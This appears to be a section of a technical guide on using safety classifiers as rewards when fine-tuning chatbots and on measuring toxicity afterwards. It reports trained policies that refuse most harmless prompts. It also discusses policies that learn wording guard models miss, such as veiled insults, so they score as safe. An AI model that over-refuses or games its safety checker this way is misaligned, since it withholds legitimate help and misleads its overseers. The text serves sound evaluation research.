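The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes training Qwen3-4B, a small chatbot, with the 4-billion-parameter guard as the judge. The chatbot can reason in writing before it answers or answer directly, and the team trained both modes with an algorithm related to GRPO. The prompts came from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests, some of them disguised. The team first sampled eight of the chatbot's answers to each prompt and dropped prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe, because the chatbot could learn nothing from them. This left about 13,700 training samples for the reasoning mode and 6,700 for direct answers.

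This filter is risky when the guard under-flags. If the guard misses every harmful answer to a prompt, the policy appears to handle that prompt safely already, and the filter removes it from training.

The first reward used only the guard's verdict:

reward = 1 if the guard rates both the reasoning and the answer "safe", otherwise 0

A "controversial" rating counted as a failure. The second, hybrid reward added a helpfulness score H from a separate preference model called WorldPM-Helpsteer2:

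- if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe, reward = min(−10, H)
- if the answer is a refusal, reward = min(−5, H)
- otherwise, reward = H

An unsafe answer can therefore earn at most −10 and a refusal at most −5, however high H is.

The team tested the policies on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. Two other models, WildGuard and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, judged safety, and WildGuard also counted refusals. The win rate comes from Arena-Hard, a general test of answer quality with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

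| Mode and reward | Safe (WildGuard) | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, before training | 64.7% | 47.5% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Direct, guard-only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Direct, hybrid | 98.1% | 86.5% | 5.3% | 10.7% |
| Reasoning, before training | 59.0% | 43.8% | 6.5% | 13.7% |
| Reasoning, guard-only | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.2% | 11.7% |
| Reasoning, hybrid | 97.4% | 83.4% | 6.2% | 16.6% |

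The guard-only policy became safe by refusing almost everything. It's unclear whether the 96.6% refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts or only the 210 harmless ones, but either way the policy refused most of the harmless prompts. If the rate covers all prompts, the policy refused at least 135 or so of the harmless ones (64%), since only 2,000 prompts were harmful. In the reasoning mode, the same calculation gives about half.

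Training with the hybrid reward raised safety, as measured by WildGuard, from about 60% to over 97% and reduced refusals. If the refusal rate covers all the prompts, the policy must have answered most harmful requests in ways that WildGuard classified as safe, instead of refusing. The reward encourages this because it also penalises refusals of harmful requests.

In direct mode, WildGuard classified 1.9% of the hybrid policy's answers as unsafe, while Qwen3-235B, the larger judge, classified 13.5% as unsafe. The larger model may simply be stricter, or the policy may have learned to write answers that guard models tend to pass. Qwen3-235B isn't fully independent either, since the team used a version of it to help label the guard's training data. The 98% safe rate from WildGuard should be quoted together with the 86% from Qwen3-235B.

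General ability mostly held up. The largest loss was in the reasoning mode, where the hybrid policy's score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%.

The hybrid reward also depends on how well the guard recognises refusals. On the WildGuard test set, it detected 98.4% of them, but about one in six of the answers it labelled as refusals were not refusals. Careful partial answers may therefore be mistaken for refusals and lose reward.

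These results are about unsafe answers in general, and the experiment doesn't report toxicity separately.

### Other ways to discourage refusals

*Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar et al., 2025) reports the same problem with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When the researchers trained the model only on harmful prompts, with a safety reward, the reward quickly levelled off, the answers became very short, and the model refused harmless questions too.

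Kim and colleagues' remedy, TARS, uses different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, OpenAI's moderation service scores the answer in several categories of harm. The reward is 1 if the highest score is below 0.1, and 1 minus that score otherwise. On harmless prompts, a preference model instead scores helpfulness from 0 to 1. The researchers tried mixes with 10% to 90% harmful prompts. A larger share of harmful prompts made the model safer but also made it refuse more. Including harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

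A model that matches keywords may refuse harmless prompts that sound risky. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, give the example of a safety-trained model that declined to explain how to beat one's wife at checkers. They train a model that can look up written safety rules before it answers. A safe answer to a harmful prompt receives a reward of 1.5. On a harmless prompt that sounds risky, a safe answer receives 0.5, and complying with the request adds another 1.0. Faulty lookups and bad formatting reduce the reward.

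After training on example answers, the paper's 4-billion-parameter policy was safe 96.0% of the time and refused 16.3% of harmless prompts. Reinforcement learning then raised safety to 98.9% and cut refusals of harmless prompts to 6.0%. Plain GRPO with the same reward did about as well, at 99.1% and 4.4%, so the improvement probably came more from the reward than from the paper's new training algorithm. The reward wasn't enough on its own, though, since safety was more than 10 percentage points lower without the earlier training on example answers.

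Training seems to have made Qwen3-4B safer without changing its average refusal rate on harmless prompts, which was 6.0% before and after. Refusals fell from 19.8% to 6.0% on OR-Bench-Hard, a test set from the same source as the harmless training prompts, but the calculated average for the other four test sets rose from 2.6% to 6.0%. Qwen3Guard supplied both the rewards and the final verdicts, so these figures need an independent check.

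The table compares the rewards for three responses to a harmless prompt that sounds risky, leaving out the terms for format and lookups.

| Reward | Helpful answer, unflagged | Refusal | Helpful answer, flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen guard-only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen hybrid | H | at most −5 | at most −10 |
| TARS | helpfulness score | helpfulness score | helpfulness score |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

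With the guard-only reward, any risk of a false alarm gives refusing a higher expected reward than answering. With the hybrid reward and an H of 0, answering has the higher expected reward as long as the risk is below 50%. With Wang and colleagues' reward, answering always does, and TARS ignores the safety classifier on these prompts. All three alternatives to the guard-only reward counteract needless refusals, and Wang and colleagues' reward and TARS also remove most or all of the penalty for false alarms.

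In exchange, they give weaker protection on prompts labelled harmless. If a TARS policy insults someone who asked an innocent question, only the helpfulness model can lower its reward. Under Wang and colleagues' formula, a truly unsafe answer that complies with such a prompt earns 1.0, twice as much as a refusal.

OpenAI tried to penalise both missed toxicity and needless refusals with written rules. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used a grader model to judge simple statements about each answer, such as whether it refuses, complies or lectures the user. They added a weighted sum of these judgements to an ordinary helpfulness reward, fitting the weights so that refusals rank high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones.

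Human evaluators compared three versions of the model:

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety rankings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Fine-tuning with the rules was slightly less safe than fine-tuning with the human rankings, but it avoided most of the needless refusals. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm the remaining unsafe answers can do. The paper's summary score weights unsafe answers and needless refusals equally, so the model with no safety training scores higher than the one that produced no unsafe content.

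Training with an earlier reward model, also built from human rankings, made the policy refuse every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Mu and colleagues traced this to the comparisons for harmless prompts, only a third of which included a low-ranked refusal. These comparisons made up just 1% of the training data. Adding more refusals as rejected answers stopped the blanket refusals. Developers who train on pairs can check whether their data has too few rejected refusals before training.

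Rules also need a capable grader. The largest grader averaged 94% accuracy on the simple statements and the smallest averaged 44%, so a small grader could easily add more errors than the rules remove.

### Why helpfulness can't replace sensitivity

None of these counterweights catches toxicity that the classifier misses, and some can even increase the incentive to produce it. A missed toxic answer and a refusal both receive 1 under the guard-only reward, but under the hybrid reward the missed answer receives H and the refusal at most −5.

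Suppose a toxic answer does what the user asked and has an H of 2. If the guard catches a share s of such answers, their average reward is

−10s + 2(1 − s)

This is higher than −5 whenever s is below 58%. A guard as cautious as the classifier with 50% sensitivity would therefore give the toxic answer a higher expected reward than a refusal. A safe answer with the same H would still score higher than either, so the policy has a good alternative if it can find one.

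Mu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on helpfulness alone made their model somewhat safer, perhaps because helpfulness data favours polite answers. But polite answers can still contain veiled contempt. If the classifier misses a kind of abuse, the developer still needs better labels or a better classifier.

### What detoxification does to dialects and identity terms

False alarms affect some groups of people more than others, and detoxified policies can inherit this disparity. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four detoxification methods on GPT-2, none of which used reinforcement learning but all of which relied on labelled Civil Comments data. The study measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. One method raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in White-aligned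 English and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

Stronger detoxification widened the gap in perplexity between African American English and White-aligned English. Perplexity was about three times as high on African American English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high with one method at its strongest setting. That last figure is extreme, but the gap widened with every method that changed perplexity. Crowdworkers also found that detoxified models continued prompts in African American English less well and were especially likely to change the subject. Xu and colleagues blame the training labels, which mark this dialect and identity terms as toxic too often.

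In the same year, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found similar losses with a 1.4-billion-parameter model in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. After strong detoxification, human raters also often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained. We would expect this as toxicity becomes rare. When 1% of answers are toxic, only 4% of the sensitive classifier's flags are correct, compared with 39% of the cautious classifier's (own calculation). Late in training, a sensitive classifier therefore mostly penalises harmless text.

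Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) made an early attempt to fix this with reinforcement learning. In *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, they trained a reward model to detect toxicity and identify which groups a comment mentions. Adding the second task raised sensitivity from 71% to 90% and the share of flags that were correct from 83% to 89%. The test left out the hardest comments, which some but fewer than half of the raters found toxic.

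After PPO with this reward, toxic continuations became rare for every group. On prompts about African Americans, the chance of at least one toxic text in 20 attempts fell from 45% to 2%. Perplexity stayed about the same or fell for most groups, but on prompts about religion it rose from 71 to 95. Faal and colleagues compared the two reward models only as classifiers and didn't train a policy on the simpler one, so the group labels may not be the reason toxicity became rare across all groups. When they removed the drift penalty, the policy kept repeating the same few words.

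Newer work suggests the problem remains, though parts of it are smaller than they looked. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested language models as hate speech detectors and found that one of them, GLM, flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. When the comparison used the same sentences with only the group changed, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of the 13 false alarms were reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. Differences in missed hate speech persisted even with identical sentences, so under-flagging can leave some groups less protected than others.

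Filters also still make more errors on some dialects. *Not Safe for All* (2026) audited safety filters for image generators in five English dialects. One filter blocked harmless prompts in one dialect 28 percentage points more often than the same requests in standard American English. Another caught slightly fewer toxic prompts in African American English. Indian English showed almost no gap, and random typos that changed the text by a similar amount didn't reproduce the effect, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain it.

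A gap in toxicity scores between dialects can affect training even when no text crosses the threshold. *How AI Fails* reports a median toxicity score of about 0.05 for posts in African American English and close to 0 for posts in standard American English. Both medians are below any normal threshold for toxicity. If the reward is 1 minus the score and β is 0.1, a difference of 0.05 works out to a drop of about 40% in the frequency of African American English relative to standard American English after ideal training. Measuring specificity at a threshold of 0.5 would not reveal this effect.

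Better labelling instructions could help. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes an experiment in which raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its likely dialect.

### Which error to favour

The case for sensitivity is that false alarms are easier to correct than missed toxicity. Users notice refusals, developers can count them easily, and a helpfulness reward or a penalty on refusals discourages them. Toxic answers that the classifier misses are scored as non-toxic, so the problem stays hidden until someone reads them, and further training on the same reward will not remove it. If the missed abuse targets particular groups, a low false alarm rate does little to offset the harm to them.

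Specificity matters most when false alarms concentrate on a dialect or an identity. A refusal penalty doesn't correct this bias, because a policy can avoid a dialect without refusing anything. Helpfulness rewards may not help either. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a study in which reward models were 4% less accurate on average on African American Language and often preferred the mainstream version. Adding such a model would push the policy away from the dialect, as the toxicity classifier already does. Specificity also matters more as toxicity gets rarer, because false alarms then make up more of the training signal.

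For most chatbots, it seems sensible to favour sensitivity at the start of fine-tuning, provided that the reward also discourages refusals and the false alarms don't cluster on particular groups. If they do cluster, the developer should fix the classifier's labels before using it, because changing the threshold would only exchange one harm for another. Once toxic answers are rare, a more specific threshold makes sense. The experiments above compare reward designs, not thresholds, so this advice rests mainly on the arithmetic.

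### What to monitor during training

Four measurements at each checkpoint cover both kinds of error.

| Measurement | Expected course | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers flagged | Falls towards the false alarm rate on harmless text | Doesn't fall, or falls far below that rate |
| Share of groups with no flag | Rises gradually | Very high from the start |
| Refusals on harmless prompts | Stays level | Rises overall, or for one group or dialect |
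| Toxic share of unflagged answers, labelled by people | Falls | Stays level or rises while flags become rarer |

When 10% of answers are toxic, the sensitive classifier flags 33% of all answers. If training removed every toxic answer and changed nothing else, the classifier would still flag 26%. A fall to 5% would mean that the policy had also stopped producing much of the harmless text that the classifier flags. For the cautious classifier, removing only the toxic answers should lower the share flagged from 5.7% to about 0.8% (calculated).

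With groups of eight, the share of groups with no flagged response starts at about 62% for the cautious classifier and 4% for the sensitive one. If the share is above 90% from the start, label rewards will hardly train the policy. The prompts may be too tame, or the classifier may be missing toxic text that the policy writes. Developers who filter prompts as the Qwen Team did should measure this share before filtering, because the filter removes these groups.

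The prompts used to measure refusals should stay the same throughout training and include innocent questions that sound risky, identity terms and several dialects. With 210 prompts and a refusal rate of 5%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so a doubling of the rate could be hard to detect. With 1,000 prompts, the margin is 1.4 points. A drop in average answer length is a useful early warning, since length fell sharply in the run that Kim and colleagues trained only on harmful prompts.

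**Human labels on unflagged answers** are the only one of the four measurements that can reveal missed toxicity. If the cautious classifier keeps missing the same toxic answers, the toxic share stays at 5.3% while every automatic measure improves. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged answers is usually enough to detect a rise from 5% to 8%, while 300 often isn't. If the share doesn't fall over several checkpoints, the developer should stop the run and retrain the classifier on the toxic answers the raters found.

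## Checking whether the fine-tuned model is less toxic

After training, the reward classifier will almost certainly flag fewer of the policy's answers, because that is what training rewarded. The count falls just as much whether the policy stops insulting people or insults them in words that the classifier misses, so the developer can't use the same classifier to tell how much less toxic the policy has become.

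### Scoring with a second classifier

Many researchers score the fine-tuned model with a different classifier. How much this helps depends on whether the second classifier catches what the first one misses. Suppose the starting policy writes 100 toxic answers, and the reward classifier and the second classifier each flag 50 of them. Training then removes the 50 that the reward classifier flagged. If the two classifiers make independent errors, the second flags 25 of the 50 that remain. But if 45 of the answers it flagged were also flagged by the reward classifier, it flags only 5 of the remaining 50, so its sensitivity drops from 50% to 10% even though it wasn't used in training.

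A developer can measure this overlap before training by running the second classifier on the labelled toxic answers that the reward classifier missed. The smaller the share the second classifier flags, the less it adds.

Classifiers trained on the same comments are likely to overlap a lot. Hartmann and colleagues point out that toxicity benchmarks usually take their labels from the rating scheme behind Perspective API's own training data. Good agreement with such a benchmark shows that a classifier follows the scheme, but not that the scheme captures toxicity. They also describe a loop in which researchers used Perspective scores to label training data for detoxification methods such as DExperts, then used Perspective to grade the results.

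In 2021, Welbl and colleagues tried to avoid this loop by using separate classifiers for filtering and evaluation. They filtered a language model's output with a BERT classifier that they had fine-tuned on Civil Comments, and measured the result with Perspective API. For toxic prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 fell from 87% to 31%. But Jigsaw's idea of toxicity shaped both classifiers, so the drop is weak evidence that the filter reduced abuse that both miss.

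A guard model or a large language model trained on other data makes a better second judge, but it has its own biases. The two judges in the Qwen Team's experiment produced very different estimates of how many answers were unsafe, and only human labels could show which estimate was more accurate.

### Correcting the measured rate

If people have measured a classifier's error rates, the developer can correct the share of answers it flags. When a share t of the answers is toxic, the classifier flags a share

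m = t · sensitivity + (1 − t) · (1 − specificity)

Solving for t gives

t = (m + specificity − 1) / J

where J is Youden's J. The cautious classifier from earlier sections has a sensitivity of 50%, a specificity of 99.2% and a J of 0.492. If it flags 5.72% of the answers, the corrected rate is (0.0572 − 0.008) / 0.492 = 10%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from screening test results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied it to language models that grade other models' answers, and several papers adopted it in 2026. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it again and requires that J not be 0. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) calls it "noisy hypothesis testing" and requires the judge to do better than random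 guessing.

The corrected rate is uncertain because all three inputs are estimates. Its standard error is approximately

SE = (1/J) · √( m(1 − m)/n + (1 − t)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀ + t² · Se(1 − Se)/n₁ )

Se is the sensitivity, Sp is the specificity, and n is the number of answers scored. n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of toxic and harmless texts that people labelled to measure the error rates. The 95% interval is t ± 1.96 · SE. Lee and colleagues' full version adds a few imaginary labels to each count, which helps with small samples.

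With 10,000 scored answers and 250 labelled texts of each kind, the cautious classifier's corrected rate is 10% plus or minus 2.6 points (arithmetic). Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. A one-point error in specificity moves the corrected rate by about 1.8 points, because nine in ten answers are harmless and the formula divides by J.

The interval widens quickly as J falls. If sensitivity is 20% instead of 50%, J is 0.19 and the margin grows to 6 points. With a sensitivity of 5%, J is 0.04 and the margin is 25 points. At a J of 0, the classifier flags the same share of answers however many are toxic, so the flagged share can't be used to estimate the toxic share.

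The formula can also give impossible negative rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to compare reviews of scientific papers, sets negative rates to zero. This is reasonable when chance explains them, but a clearly negative rate is a sign that the assumed specificity is wrong. The same study resamples the error rates along with the papers, so its intervals include the uncertainty in both.

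A flag rate of zero doesn't show that the fine-tuned model is non-toxic. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a chatbot that takes food orders. Its automatic check flagged none of 100 conversations, while people confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. No correction can recover the true defect rate from a reading of zero. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but nobody had connected its judgements to the pass-or-fail verdict. A toxicity classifier's scores may also be informative even when it flags nothing.

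### When training changes the error rates

The correction works only if the error rates were measured on text similar to the text being scored, and fine-tuning changes the text. Suppose 10% of the answers are toxic both before and after training, but the policy has shifted from open insults to veiled ones. Assume for illustration that this shift lowers the cautious classifier's sensitivity from 50% to 20% and leaves its specificity at 99.2%.

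| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True toxic rate | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 20% |
| Share flagged | 5.7% | 2.7% |
| Corrected with the old error rates | 10% | 3.9% |
| Corrected with new error rates | 10% | 10% |

The share flagged falls by half, although the model is no less toxic. Correcting that share with the old error rates makes the false improvement more convincing, because the toxic rate then seems to have fallen by six points instead of three.

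Specificity can change too. The sensitive classifier (95.2% sensitivity, 74% specificity) flags 33% of answers when 10% are toxic. If the policy learns to avoid harmless phrases that the classifier wrongly flags, specificity might rise to 90%, and the share flagged would fall to 19% even though 10% of answers were still toxic. Correcting that share with the old error rates would give a toxicity rate of −11%, which a developer who sets negative values to zero would report as no toxicity. A change of language could have a similar effect, since Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective API is biased towards scoring German text as more toxic.

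Lee and colleagues say that their correction stays unbiased when the test data differ from the labelled data. This is true if the two sets differ only in their share of toxic answers. They assume that the judge's error rates are the same on both sets, because it is common practice to use the same judge and instructions for both. That justification is weak for a policy trained against the judge.

The best evidence that correcting with shared error rates can make a comparison less accurate comes from *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), in which language models graded two other models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points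 behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 that excluded the true difference.

Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equally accurate, correcting both with the same error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, even though the judge's J did not differ clearly between them. Fiedler compared two unrelated models on exam questions, not one model before and after fine-tuning. The problem could well be worse with fine-tuning, because training a policy on the judge's rewards can push it towards the judge's errors.

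### How many answers people need to label

The developer has to measure the classifier's sensitivity again on the fine-tuned model's own answers. If the classifier flags 272 of 10,000 answers, there are at least two possible explanations. Training may have worked, so that 3.9% of the answers are toxic and sensitivity is still 50%, or toxicity may not have fallen at all, so that 10% are toxic and sensitivity is 20%.

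Having raters check a random sample of 300 unflagged answers is usually enough to tell these explanations apart. Under the first explanation, 2% of unflagged answers are toxic, so raters would find about 6. Under the second, 8% are toxic, so they would find about 25. Checking only the 272 flagged answers can't separate the explanations, because raters would find about 195 toxic answers under the first and 200 under the second.

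Estimating the new sensitivity takes more work. Suppose raters label all 272 flagged answers and find 200 toxic, then label 1,000 unflagged answers and find 82 toxic. Scaling the second count up to all the unflagged answers gives about 800 toxic answers that the classifier missed. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 200 / 1,000 = 20%, with an interval of roughly 17% to 24%. A simple random sample would need about 5,600 labels to be as precise. The same labels also give a direct estimate that 10% of the answers are toxic, so the developer no longer needs the correction.

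The table shows what the classifier contributes when people are already labelling some of the tuned policy's answers. It gives the calculated margin of error for three ways to estimate the toxic rate, assuming that people label a random 500 of the 10,000 answers and that 10% of all the answers are toxic.

| Method | Sensitivity 50% | Sensitivity 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Share that the raters call toxic | ± 2.6 points | ± 2.6 points |
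| Rogan–Gladen correction, error rates from the 500 labels | ± 3.3 points | ± 7.1 points |
| Raters' share, adjusted with the classifier's flags | ± 2.1 points | ± 2.5 points |

Here, using the labels to correct the classifier gives a worse estimate than using the labels alone. Lee and colleagues found the same with human preferences in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. None of the seven judges they plotted was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat using the same number of human labels directly, although one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

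The last row uses prediction-powered inference, which starts from the raters' share and adjusts it for luck in the sample:

estimate = raters' toxic share + λ · (share flagged in all answers − share flagged in the sample)

If the raters call 10% of the 500 answers toxic, and the classifier flags 6.0% of those 500 but 5.7% of all 10,000, the sample was probably slightly more toxic than the full set. Setting λ to about 0.8, which minimises the variance here, lowers the estimate to 9.8%. When the classifier is poor, the best λ is small and the estimate depends mostly on the human labels. Fiedler found this method the most reliable of those compared, although in biology it put Gemma about 14 points ahead instead of 4.8.

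To measure the improvement, raters should label answers from the starting and tuned policies to the same kinds of prompts, mixed together so that the raters don't know which policy wrote each answer. With 500 labeled answers from each policy, a drop from 10% to 5% has a margin of error of about 3.3 points, which is small enough to show that toxicity fell but too large to measure the drop precisely.

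### What human raters found after detoxification

In one of the more careful comparisons, Welbl and colleagues had at least three people judge whether each of 300 continuations per model version added to the toxicity of its prompt. Few continuations from the detoxified versions had high Perspective scores, so they oversampled the high-scoring ones and reweighted the ratings afterwards. Average human ratings fell along with the Perspective scores, so the methods reduced toxicity as people judge it.

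After the strongest interventions, most continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 were false positives. In the model trained on the most heavily filtered text, 30.2% of continuations scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Perspective also flagged at least one of this model's continuations for 22% of prompts in African American English, compared with 14% of prompts in White-aligned English. Human raters found no such gap, though there were only 100 samples per group.

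Some of the disagreement came from testing on 20-token continuations, which often gave too little context to judge and could cut a harmless word down to "ass". Scoring longer passages and dropping unfinished sentences avoids both problems, and agreement with human raters tended to improve with longer text.

In this study, the classifier overestimated the remaining toxicity, which is the opposite of the error in the worked example. That doesn't make the example unlikely, because the team selected high-scoring text for its raters, which helps find false alarms but is a poor way to find missed abuse. The team also reduced toxicity by filtering and steering, without reinforcement learning, so its models had less opportunity to learn wording that the classifier misses.

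Later papers often include human ratings, but on a small scale. *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (2024) compared its method with three others on 50 prompts each. Its text scored lower than one rival's on automatic measures of fluency, but people found it more fluent. With 50 prompts, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Four people rated the outputs of *DetoxLLM* (2024), which rewrites toxic text, for 200 texts. Where a non-toxic rewrite was possible, they judged 67.5% of its rewrites non-toxic and faithful to the meaning, compared with 40.6% for an earlier system.

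Side-by-side comparisons like the first of these show which method people prefer but don't measure how often each method's output is toxic. Welbl and colleagues warn that these comparisons can also magnify small differences between harmless texts.

### The end of Perspective API

Perspective API will soon be unavailable for these comparisons. In late July 2026, Jigsaw's notice still gave December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, and Hartmann and colleagues' paper, revised in August, gives the same date. Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another service. It also stopped considering requests for higher quotas in February, so anyone rescoring a large collection has to stay within their existing limit.

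Published Perspective scores were hard to compare because Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a list of changes. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the same text from the 37 models in the toxicity part of HELM, a widely used set of language-model benchmarks, and got a different ranking, even though only the classifier had changed. If a paper compares a new score for its own model with a rival's published score from 2021, the apparent progress may come from an update to Perspective API.

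After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to use it to check which of these comparisons still hold. Researchers also won't be able to get Perspective scores for new policies, so they can't add those policies to old results tables. They can rescore the text their earlier models wrote with another classifier, but only if they saved that text and not just an average score.

Saved results also need to be stored with the settings that produced them. AIMS keeps item-level HELM results for RealToxicityPrompts, but HELM used 5 continuations per prompt and the original benchmark used 25. If each continuation independently has a 5% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation is 23% with 5 continuations and 72% with 25, so by this measure the same model would appear about three times as toxic with the original settings.

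Hartmann and colleagues urge researchers to archive their Perspective scores before the shutdown, along with the query date, the threshold and, if known, the API version. They have released scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The release identifies the texts but doesn't include them, and some of the original posts may have disappeared. The scores will help researchers study Perspective API and compare new classifiers with it, but they don't cover outputs from future policies. A new classifier could be trained on the scores to imitate Perspective, but it would copy Perspective's blind spots.

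For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open-weight classifiers reported alongside them. Another company's service would have the same problem as the old one, since its model can also change. OpenAI's moderation service, for example, can change the model without changing its name. A downloaded classifier stays the same, as long as the developer records the exact version and, for a guard model, the full written policy it was given.

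A record that others can check should also include the prompts, the sampling settings, every scored answer, the human labels and the raters' instructions. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and J with intervals, and the difference in J between the models being compared. For a fine-tuned policy, that means measuring the classifier's error rates separately on answers from before and after training.
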